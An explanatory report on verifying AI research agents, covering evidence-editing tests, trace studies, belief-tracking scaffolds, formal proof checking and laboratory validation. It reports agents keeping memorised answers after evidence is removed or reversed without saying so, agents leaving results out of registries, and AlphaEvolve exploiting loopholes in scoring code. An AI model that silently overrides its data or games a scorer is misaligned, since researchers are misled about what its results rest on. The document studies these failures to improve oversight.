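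In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked agents which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in data from human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li then deleted every measurement of PECAM1 from the data and asked again. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left", and earned full marks under the benchmark's scoring rules.

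### Why one run is not enough

Evidence grounding is the property that a conclusion changes when the evidence for it is removed or reversed. Zhang and Li prove that nobody can establish it from a single run, however closely they read the record:

1. Take any run of an agent on a dataset, including its code, the outputs it saw and its final answer.
2. Imagine a second agent that does exactly the same on this dataset.
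3. Suppose the two agents differ on an edited dataset, in which the evidence points to another answer. The first agent changes its answer and the second keeps the old one.
4. An evaluator who has seen only the original run has identical material for both agents and must give them the same score, although only the first follows the evidence.

The proof applies both to a reviewer who reads the whole transcript and to a program that grades the final answer. The agent's own explanation does not help either, because it may not match what produced the answer. The only way to find out whether the conclusion follows the evidence is to change the evidence and run the agent again. Bisht and colleagues describe the same habit in human science. Researchers learn to ask what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, even when they welcome the result. People seldom ask this without training.

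### Editing the evidence

The procedure starts with a reference statistic, fixed in advance, that determines which answer the data support. For the tendon question, this statistic is a gene's average expression in endothelial cells minus its average expression in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference is the supported answer. Zhang and Li then make three edited versions of the data.

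| Version | Edit in the tendon example | Answer the data support | Response that follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Preserved | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename cells and donors | PECAM1 | Same answer as before |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None | A different answer, or a statement that the data cannot decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | PAX7 |

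Zhang and Li recompute the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit worked. The edit has to change every copy of the measurements, including the raw counts, and the files must not reveal it. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored in the header of a compressed file. Zhang and Li therefore run all versions, including the original, through one program that removes such traces. They then give each version to the same agent in a fresh workspace, with the same prompt and no web access.

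Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent gives the correct answer on the original data and also responds properly to both changes in the evidence. If *a* is the agent's answer, *c* the correct answer and *c*′ the answer that the reversed data support, it is the probability that

*a*(original) = *c*, and
*a*(withdrawn) ≠ *a*(original) or the agent states that the data cannot decide, and
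*a*(reversed) = *c*′.

A strict version of the measure requires the explicit statement when the evidence is missing, so a mere change of answer does not count.

Six agents answered the tendon question in 16 runs, and all 16 were correct on the original data. Only three runs, all with Claude Haiku 4.5, also met the conditions for the reversed data and for the data with PECAM1 deleted. Two runs with GPT-5.6 Terra switched to PAX7 on the reversed data but still chose PECAM1 without comment after it was deleted, probably by ruling out the other genes. The remaining 11 runs kept PECAM1 throughout. Accuracy was therefore 100 percent, while evidence-grounded accuracy was 19 percent. On the reversed data, the official scoring gave full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the change and no marks to the five that followed it.

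The tendon question is flawed because of the phrase "was used". Taken literally, the question is about which marker the original researchers used to identify the cells, and editing the data does not change that. This partly excuses an agent that recalls the answer.

### How often agents followed the data

The three Claude agents averaged 95 percent accuracy across 18 questions about single-cell data, which measure gene activity in individual cells. They scored 83 percent when given only the question and a short background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 percent.

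| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, using Sonnet 5 | 100% | not run | 67% | 39% |

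Random variation does not explain the gap. The Claude agents gave the same answer on the original and preserved versions in 98 percent of comparisons, the same rate at which two runs on the original data agreed. Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after a deletion without saying that evidence was missing. Under the strict measure, all six agents scored between 17 and 28 percent.

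The multiple-choice format accounts for part of the failure on withdrawn evidence. The Claude agents said the data were insufficient in 35 percent of these runs, but still chose the original answer in 84 percent of those cases because they had to pick one. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the agents took it in 57 percent of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on intact data. The credit they earned for the original answer fell from 77 to 31 percent. A research system should always be able to report that its data are insufficient to answer the question.

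The answer format can't explain failures on the reversed data, because the newly supported answer was among the options. The Claude agents chose it in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent. Keeping the original answer could be reasonable when the data contradict established biology. When Zhang and Li moved the expression of the gene RHO from one type of light-sensing cell to another, Sonnet concluded that the RHO column was mislabelled and answered "from known biology". It was right to suspect the column, which had been altered. But in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only 67 percent of the time. A system that overrules its data should at least report that it has done so, and it should treat the claim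 as unsettled.

To test whether prior knowledge was interfering, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the questions and the data.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

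The agents analysed the data almost as well without the names, and they followed the evidence far more often. Names carry cues other than the memorised answer, so competition from prior knowledge may not fully explain the improvement. Still, hiding labels is an easy precaution wherever the agent can choose its analysis without knowing what the labels mean. It helps less when evidence is missing, because agents can still check which options remain and pick the missing one.

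These percentages are rough because they rest on only 18 questions. A single statistic could decide 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. The 95 percent interval for how often Opus follows reversed evidence therefore runs from 39 to 80 percent. The withdrawal test is also ambiguous because the agent chooses from a fixed set of answers. An agent that measures three of four genes and rules them out has used the data, even though its answer stays the same when the fourth gene's data are removed.

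The problem may also be smaller in research on open questions, where the model has no memorised answer. Zhang and Li tested this with four synthetic genetics problems. When they transformed the data, the Claude agents' answers changed to match 53 percent of the time, while two runs on unchanged data agreed 47 percent of the time. Imprecise analysis seemed to be the main limit. But a research system still has expectations about open questions, such as that a popular training method will work, and these could have a similar effect to memorised answers.

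In the batch-size example, an operator can test the claim that the smaller batch is better by swapping the labels on the two sets of loss figures and giving the files to a fresh copy of the agent. If it still reports that the smaller batch is better, the conclusion did not come from the figures. To remove the evidence instead, the operator would shuffle the figures between the two sets and check that the difference in their averages is close to zero. Both tests repeat only the analysis, which takes far less computing time than repeating the 58 training runs.

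### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

Editing the data shows that an agent ignored evidence, but not where in its work this happened. To find where, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their messages and tool calls. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025.

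Claude Sonnet 4.5 also annotated a sample of the traces, apparently 626 of them. It labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgment, and then linked the steps, for instance where a piece of evidence contradicted a hypothesis. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns:

- in 68 percent of traces, the agent ignored evidence it had collected;
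- in 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested;
- in 26 percent, it revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it;
- in 7 percent, it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

The 68 percent figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, and the share of results that went unused may be much lower. The annotation instructions treated every tool output as evidence, however routine. They also required the annotating model to omit links it was unsure of, which can make a used result look unused. Runs with many tool calls are therefore more likely to count as failures. This may be why the rate was 81 percent for Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, and 35 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

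The 26 percent figure is also easy to misread, because the other 74 percent includes runs in which no evidence contradicted the hypothesis. Contradictions that the agent never resolved are a more direct sign of trouble. They occurred in 23 percent of Sonnet's traces, 24 percent of GPT-4o's and 8 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Three experts checked the annotations on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels. But the paper's appendix gives inconsistent results for individual models. A table there lists Sonnet's rate of revision after refutation as 41 percent, while the accompanying text lists it as 4 percent. The study is good evidence that these failures were common in models of that period, but weak evidence of their exact rates.

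Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly on newer models, although later work has found similar failures. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 64 submissions from nine agents working on open research problems. Some agents accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 243 runs in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, tried to discover altered laws of physics from simulated experiments. In 15.7 percent of runs, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. In 25.1 percent, it made claims that its own data did not support. These categories are narrower than those in the trace study, so the rates are not comparable.

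Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds, the programs that prompt a model and run its tools, cannot fix the problem alone. In their statistical model of task success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 percent. However, they compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops that kept no separate record of hypotheses, so a scaffold built to track beliefs might do better.

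### Tying each change of belief to evidence

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold of this kind, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry, along with a prediction that can be tested and the probability that the hypothesis is true. The software then enforces several rules:

- The probability can change only when the agent attaches a piece of evidence, states whether it supports or refutes the hypothesis, and gives a reason for the new value.
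- For a computation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the setup was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the evidence stays on file but the probability does not move.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further if it gives a reason.
- It can refine or merge only hypotheses that already have evidence or a verdict.

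Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions in materials science. Each was about which crystal structure a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces favours for a family of compounds, and why. The agent could not look up the answers because they depend on how that model behaves. In one run, it gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, and the evidence lowered this to 0.14. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18, after which the agent looked for a different explanation. The registry shows which result caused each change.

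The researchers compared the protocol with a planning agent that used the same language model, GPT-5.5, and the same computational tools, and they ran each setup three times. The planning agent used 83 percent of its research steps for tests and none for updating beliefs. Under the protocol, a belief update came directly after new evidence 78 percent of the time. Much of this difference comes from the design of the comparison, since only the protocol gave the agent a tool for recording a probability. The experiment did not measure whether the protocol made the conclusions more accurate.

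The rules ensure that each change of belief has evidence attached, but not that the evidence justifies the change. The agent chooses the probabilities itself, so a threshold of 0.8 does not limit false positives the way POPPER's e-values do. It also certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these favourites severely enough. A partial test would be to reverse the results for a favourite and check whether its probability falls.

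An agent can also leave evidence out of the registry. In one run with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. An outside program could easily detect this by looking for hypotheses without evidence.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence that tracking beliefs improves results. In their system, EpiCompass, each hypothesis is a formula or program that makes predictions. After every experiment, the system runs all the hypotheses on all the data so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model uses these labels to assign probabilities to the hypotheses and reviews the whole record before submitting an answer.

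With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, EpiCompass found the correct physical law in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 46.6 percent for a simple loop. The share of runs in which the agent kept a hypothesis despite recognising conflicts fell from 15.7 to 9.5 percent. Unsupported claims fell from 25.1 to 19.8 percent, but that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers removed only the belief updates, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on the physics problems and 11.1 points on a set of enzyme problems. So most of the gain in physics came from other parts of the system, such as comparing four candidate hypotheses at a time. The results are still evidence against the view that scaffolds make almost no difference.

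*EvoSCM* (2026) stores an agent's beliefs as explicit causal models, which it revises after experiments. Other language models can then use the same causal models.

### Refusing when no hypothesis fits

A system can follow its evidence and still be wrong if the true explanation is not among its hypotheses, because a comparison always ranks one of them best, even when all are false. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) addresses this problem with CARTOGRAPH, a program that chooses experiments for a fixed library of mathematical models and can refuse to accept any of them.

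CARTOGRAPH chooses an experiment by working out what the earlier ones left undetermined. Suppose the models differ in two coefficients, *a* and *b*, and the first experiment measures only *a* + *b*. Raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount would leave the result unchanged, so the data don't constrain *a* − *b*. Repeating the experiment would not help, but measuring *a* − *b* would determine both coefficients.

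CARTOGRAPH does the same for many coefficients at once. It builds a matrix *H* whose rows describe how the differences between the models' predictions depend on the disputed coefficients. In the example, *H* is the single row (1, 1), and the unresolved direction is (1, −1), because multiplying the two gives zero. In general, the unresolved directions are those in which *H* has singular values at or near zero. CARTOGRAPH selects the experiment expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty in these directions. Once no such direction is left, the question is resolved with respect to the library.

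A separate check decides whether the library is good enough. After each experiment, CARTOGRAPH fits every model to the data and calculates

ρ = (misfit of the best-fitting model) / (size of the observed features).

For a drug, the features include its peak concentration in the blood and how quickly that concentration then falls. If the misfit ρ exceeds a threshold δ, the system selects no model and withdraws any earlier choice. If ρ is below δ, the system selects the best model, provided that it beats the runner-up by a set margin. Shah and Kartik set δ at the 95th percentile of the misfits that occur when the true model is in the library, so even then the check would block a selection about one time in 20.

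The check was tested on four simulated drugs, with a library of three standard models of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug taken by mouth. Three of the drugs behaved in ways that no model in the library could represent. The fourth followed a slightly altered version of a library model.

| True behaviour of the drug | In the library? | Final ρ | Result with δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate of elimination changes over time | No | 0.340 | Model named, then revoked |
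| Elimination reaches a maximum rate | No | 0.260 | Model named, then revoked |
| The drug passes from the liver back into the gut | No | 0.325 | Model named, then revoked |
| Slightly altered library model | Yes | 0.134 | Model named and kept |

In all three failures, the system chose a wrong model in the first rounds, when there were too few data to show that it fit poorly. A research system that built on such an early choice would also have to undo the later work. The usual measure of uncertainty did not help detect these errors, because the best-fitting model's predictions had low uncertainty even when the model was wrong. The result depends heavily on the threshold δ. The system accepted one of the three wrong models at 0.30 and all three at 0.35.

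Shah and Kartik also applied a version of the check to 40 positive claims from A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that makes new materials. Manual re-analysis had found four of these claims inconclusive. The check flagged all four, along with four of the 36 confirmed claims. A simpler rule based only on the proportion of intended material in each sample did equally well. The threshold came from confirmed claims in the same set, so the audit is not an independent test of the error rate. Still, it suggests that a simple numerical check could have flagged the doubtful claims for human review before publication.

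CARTOGRAPH calculates the misfit between the data and its library of hypotheses, rather than relying on an agent to certify its own evidence, and a language model need only propose experiments. This requires hypotheses that make numerical predictions, which many hypotheses in biology or social science do not. The library must also exclude models flexible enough to fit any data, because they would never trigger a refusal. After a refusal, the system needs a new hypothesis and fresh data to test it on.

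## Choosing a validator: proof checkers, executable tests and laboratory assays

A pass is stronger evidence from some validators than from others. Ding and colleagues sort verification signals into eight tiers. The top tier is sound formal verifiers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Executable tests and physical oracles, such as laboratory assays, come next. The three lowest tiers are human judgment, weak signals and a model's own assessment. The table compares the main kinds of validator, with rough costs and delays.

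| Validator | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | The stated theorem follows from the stated axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | Writing the formal proof takes most of the effort; checking it takes seconds to hours |
| Executable test | The program reaches this score on this test | Whether the score measures what matters | Computing time, from seconds to days |
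| Laboratory assay | These samples gave this reading under these conditions | Whether someone interpreted the reading correctly, and whether the effect occurs elsewhere | Materials and laboratory time, usually days to months |
| Human expert | A qualified person found no serious flaw | Any flaw that the person missed | Hours to months of scarce time |
| Model's opinion | A model found the output convincing | Errors that the model tends to make or overlook | Seconds to minutes, at very low cost |

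The type of claim limits which validators can check it. A mathematical proof can't show that a drug works, nor can a theorem about every number be established by an assay. A single result may also need several validators. For a new sorting program, a proof can establish that it always sorts correctly, but only timing it can establish that it runs 10 percent faster on current processors.

Asking a model to judge a finding is the easiest way to check it, but also the least reliable. Ding and colleagues cite a report from ChemCrow's developers, who built the chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own output.

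### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI agents write mathematics that a computer can check. A statement in Lean is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. Authors rarely write the whole expression by hand and instead use commands called tactics to construct it. Lean then passes the expression to its kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of rules to check whether the expression has the required type. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced the expression, so if the kernel is correct, a mistake by any of them cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

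The kernel does not judge the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add a line that declares the Riemann hypothesis to be an axiom, and the kernel will then accept a one-line "proof" of it. The word "sorry", which authors use to mark a gap in an unfinished proof, also works by adding an axiom. For this reason Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

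- two statements that imply each other are equal;
- it is possible to choose an element from any collection that is not empty;
- equivalent objects become equal when someone groups them into classes.

Nor does the kernel check what a statement means. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, states it roughly as follows:

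for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that the negative even numbers are zeros of the zeta function. The function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there by convention. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes this point because, if the assigned value were zero, the statement would be false without the condition, for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

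Such conventions can mislead people who write proofs. A Lean discussion thread in the *Zulip Chat Archive* concerns an earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its author admitted not fully understanding how Lean handles restrictions on a function's domain, then rebuilt the project, removed all axioms and placeholders, and reported that it compiled cleanly. But the author described the main result as a biconditional. Proving a biconditional shows that two statements are equivalent but does not by itself prove either one, and the hypothesis remained open.

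On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone more than a year to read at one line every two seconds, day and night. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct one day after its release. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had already published many of the checks on the day of the release. The table combines the Lean community's account with Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

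| What could have gone wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's statement | Correct |
| The code does not build | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors in 175,187 modules; everyone obtained the same exported proof |
| Alpöge's library proves some other theorem | Two independent tools compared it with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
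| The proof uses extra axioms | Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Someone altered the library underneath | Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| The kernel has a bug, or the code bypassed it | Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, went through the proof again | All accepted it |

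Successful compilation does not guarantee that Lean's kernel has checked a theorem, because Lean code can run other code while it builds, and malicious or careless code could insert a theorem without sending it through the kernel. Exporting the bare proof and checking it with a separate program ensures that it is checked. A second checker also guards against bugs in the first, since programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to contain the same error.

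The checks took hours. Compilation finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and the kernel had rechecked every module by about 18:17. The independent checker nanoda accepted the complete proof at 19:05, after running for less than 28 minutes. When Sutherland last updated the page that evening, one comparison and one further kernel check were still running. The Lean community reported the next day that the comparison had succeeded and that Lean's official kernel had accepted the exported proof.

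Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model found the proof. The agent only ran the checkers. Its connection to the company would be a serious weakness if it had assessed the mathematics itself. Dozens of other people could repeat the work and compare the resulting files, so someone would soon have discovered a false report.

People therefore settled what the statement meant, and programs checked the rest. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib more than a year before the proof. The statement worked much like a preregistered plan, because other people had already fixed it and Alpöge could not adjust it to fit what Claude could prove.

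A research system could apply the same method without a person inspecting each proof. The operator supplies a file with the statement, and the agent supplies the proof. Comparator, a tool that Lean's website lists among the launches of June 2026, then examines the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the submitted code can affect, and exports the proof and checks it independently. A person then needs to do work once per question, however many attempts the agent makes.

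That saving is smaller when the system poses its own questions. Each new conjecture needs a new formal statement, often with new definitions, and somebody has to decide whether the statement and definitions express the intended idea. A system could prove hundreds of theorems about a badly defined object, and the kernel would accept all of them. An agent can catch some of these errors by trying to prove that the definition covers a familiar case, or that the statement has no trivial solution. These tests reduce human reading, but somebody still has to judge what the definition is for.

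Formal checking is also spreading beyond pure mathematics. Lean's website mentions new libraries for economic theory and mathematical statistics. A proof in one of them can establish that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions, but empirical evidence is needed to determine whether a real market or dataset meets those assumptions.

### Executable tests

An executable test runs a program and scores the result. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, has a language model write short programs, runs them and puts the best ones back into the prompt as examples for the next attempt. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. The evaluator checks that a set is valid and counts its points. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a valid set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496.

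In this case the score is itself a mathematical result, because a valid set of 512 points proves that a set of that size exists, however the program found it. The same is true of AlphaTensor, another Google DeepMind system, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and, as Ding and colleagues note, accepts only algebraically valid results. But a score of 512 does not prove that no larger set exists. It is much easier to show by search that a result is possible than to show that it is the best possible.

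AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the method to larger programs and to any task for which someone can write scoring code. The weak point is that code. Terence Tao and three co-authors used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it was good at exploiting flaws in the scoring code, such as too much tolerance for approximate solutions.

Suppose an evaluator scores a program by how many points it places in a square, with each point at least one unit from the others, and allows an error of 0.001 for rounding. The program can place the points 0.999 units apart and sometimes fit in an extra one. The evaluator counts the points correctly but accepts an arrangement that breaks the rule. Exact arithmetic would remove this loophole.

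In empirical science, the score usually matches the research question less closely. ERA, a Google system from 2025, writes scientific software and searches for versions that score higher on a chosen measure. When it forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, the score compared its forecasts with actual admissions, which is close to what a health agency wants to know. ERA also wrote methods for combining single-cell data from different experiments. These methods scored higher for removing technical differences while keeping biological ones, and the score depended partly on cell types that people had already labelled. A method could therefore score well and still erase a rare cell type that nobody had labelled.

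Wang and colleagues classify this as a Goodhart-style failure, after the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people make it a target. They argue that self-improving loops make the problem worse, because the score also shapes what the system tries next. Programs that gain extra points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code survive and become the starting point for later ones. Using several measures helps only if they remain separate. ASI-Evolve, one of the systems Wang and colleagues audited, combines three objectives into one number, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

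The batch-size experiment has the same weakness. A smaller batch may let the model complete more training steps in five minutes and so reach a lower loss. The test measures this correctly, and careful statistics would confirm it, but the larger batch might reach a lower loss if both versions trained for ten hours. The operator can either limit the claim to five-minute runs on this machine or add a longer test before accepting the general claim. Karpathy's trial on a larger model was a further test of this kind.

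It also helps to score the consequences of a change instead of the change itself. Ding and colleagues give the example of Eureka, which writes reward functions, the code that determines which behavior earns points when another model is trained. Eureka keeps a new reward function only if training with it measurably improves. This takes more computation than asking a model whether the code looks sensible, but it rejects functions that only look sensible.

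### Laboratory assays

An assay supplies evidence that computation alone cannot. In most laboratories, a person reads the result and decides what to do next. To automate that step, the system has to wait for the measurement and use it to decide which candidates to keep.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses laboratory assays as its validator. Its agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, chose a process in retinal cells that a drug might improve, and ranked existing drugs. People tested the leading candidates on cells in the laboratory. Another agent analysed the measurements, and Robin used the analysis to propose further experiments and drugs. Wang and colleagues describe a loop that treats a candidate as validated only after a laboratory assay has confirmed it. Latent-Y does the same for antibody design, with laboratory tests in each campaign.

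Such systems are still unusual. Among the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues coded, nine had the highest level of autonomy. Seven only repeated runs mechanically, and an eighth had no outside check of its developers' claims. The ninth was CAMEO, a materials research system from 2020 that predates language-model agents. The sample consists mostly of systems for computational research, so it does not contradict what Wang and colleagues report about Robin and Latent-Y.

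Robin's assays showed that the drugs affected cells in a dish. Clinical trials would be needed to show that they slow macular degeneration in patients. A system that accepts the assay result should record it as an effect on cells, because a later agent that reads only "effective against macular degeneration" would build on a claim nobody has tested.

Assays are also slow. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the initial prompt. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, a process that takes weeks, and found at least one working design for 14 of the targets. The two best models had overall success rates above 20 percent, but the rates for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90 percent. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular design will work, so the system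 still has to wait for the assay.

Assay delays affect what the system can discover, because an agent can produce thousands of designs while a laboratory tests one batch. A faster validator, often a computer model, therefore has to screen the designs first. If the model rejects a good design, the laboratory never tests it, so the mistake goes uncorrected. An operator can estimate how often this happens by sending a few rejected designs to the laboratory along with the selected ones.

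Assays also make errors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 compounds really work, and that an assay detects 90 percent of those and gives a false positive for 5 percent of the rest. It will produce 9 true positives and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 percent of the positives are real. Retesting the positives with a second assay that has the same error rates but unrelated errors would leave about 8 true positives and 2 or 3 false ones, so about 77 percent would be real. But if the false positives come from a property that disturbs both assays, such as glowing under the detector's light, nearly all of them may test positive again. The second assay should therefore use a different physical principle.

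A reading also needs interpretation, which was the subject of the dispute about the A-Lab, the autonomous materials laboratory in Berkeley whose claims Shah and Kartik audited. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. To find out what a sample contained, the laboratory directed X-rays at the powder and recorded the angles at which they scattered most strongly. Each crystal structure, or phase, produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. Software compared the measured pattern with those of candidate phases and estimated how much of each was present.

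In 2024, a group of chemists reexamined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed position. The two arrangements can produce very similar patterns, so software that considers only the predicted version can find a good match and report success. The critics accepted that the robots had made and measured something, but they objected to how the compounds were identified from the patterns and judged automated analysis of such patterns not yet reliable.

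The later manual re-analysis that Shah and Kartik used was more favorable, leaving only four of the 40 claims inconclusive. But it does not answer all of the criticism, because confirming that a sample contains the intended material does not show that the material is new. The dispute shows that the loop needed a stronger check, in which the software's candidates include disordered and previously known phases and the system can report that none fits. Neutron scattering can often distinguish elements that X-rays cannot distinguish well.

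### Novelty is a separate question

None of these validators can determine whether a result is new. A proof checker accepts a theorem from an old textbook, and an assay gives the same reading whether or not the effect is already known. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that were already published. A website had listed the problems as open only because its owner did not know of a solution.

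Developers often don't explain how they check for novelty. They reported a method for only 38 percent of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded. That figure is approximate, because a second coder agreed less often on novelty than on simpler matters such as whether the code was public.

A dispute about viral DNA shows how hard the question can be. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that Claude had discovered a system called ART "with only high-level direction from our scientists". ART occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes.

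The agents' task was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), they worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed the repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. Anthropic's preprint on the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites the transcripts of these sessions as evidence that Claude identified the family by examining its DNA directly.

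Some parts of the claim are better supported than others. The repeats are in the DNA sequences, which other researchers can examine. In laboratory tests, the cell copied them into a set of distinct short RNAs, and in published data from one virus these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Nobody has shown that the system edits genes, and Constantin reports that Anthropic's scientists still have to show that the enzyme works and that it acts on these RNAs.

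The enzyme was already known. Anthropic claims novelty for the repeats and the partner protein, which Claude appeared to be the first to notice. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports him saying that his team had been sharing its research with the model and that the new finding matched their work.

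The most detailed account, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), draws on an interview that Mestre gave to CNN. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says its own part was limited to the initial prompt and the later laboratory work, but it did not reply to CNN's request for comment.

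Mestre's dated drafts could settle whether he knew of the system first, but they are unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare them with the preprint. Even if he did, that would not show that his work reached the agents, through training data or in some other way, because two groups that study the same sequences can notice the same pattern. Records of what went into the model and the prompt would be better evidence on that point than the similarity of the findings.

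Other biologists questioned the discovery's value, regardless of who made it. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and said it deserved further investigation.

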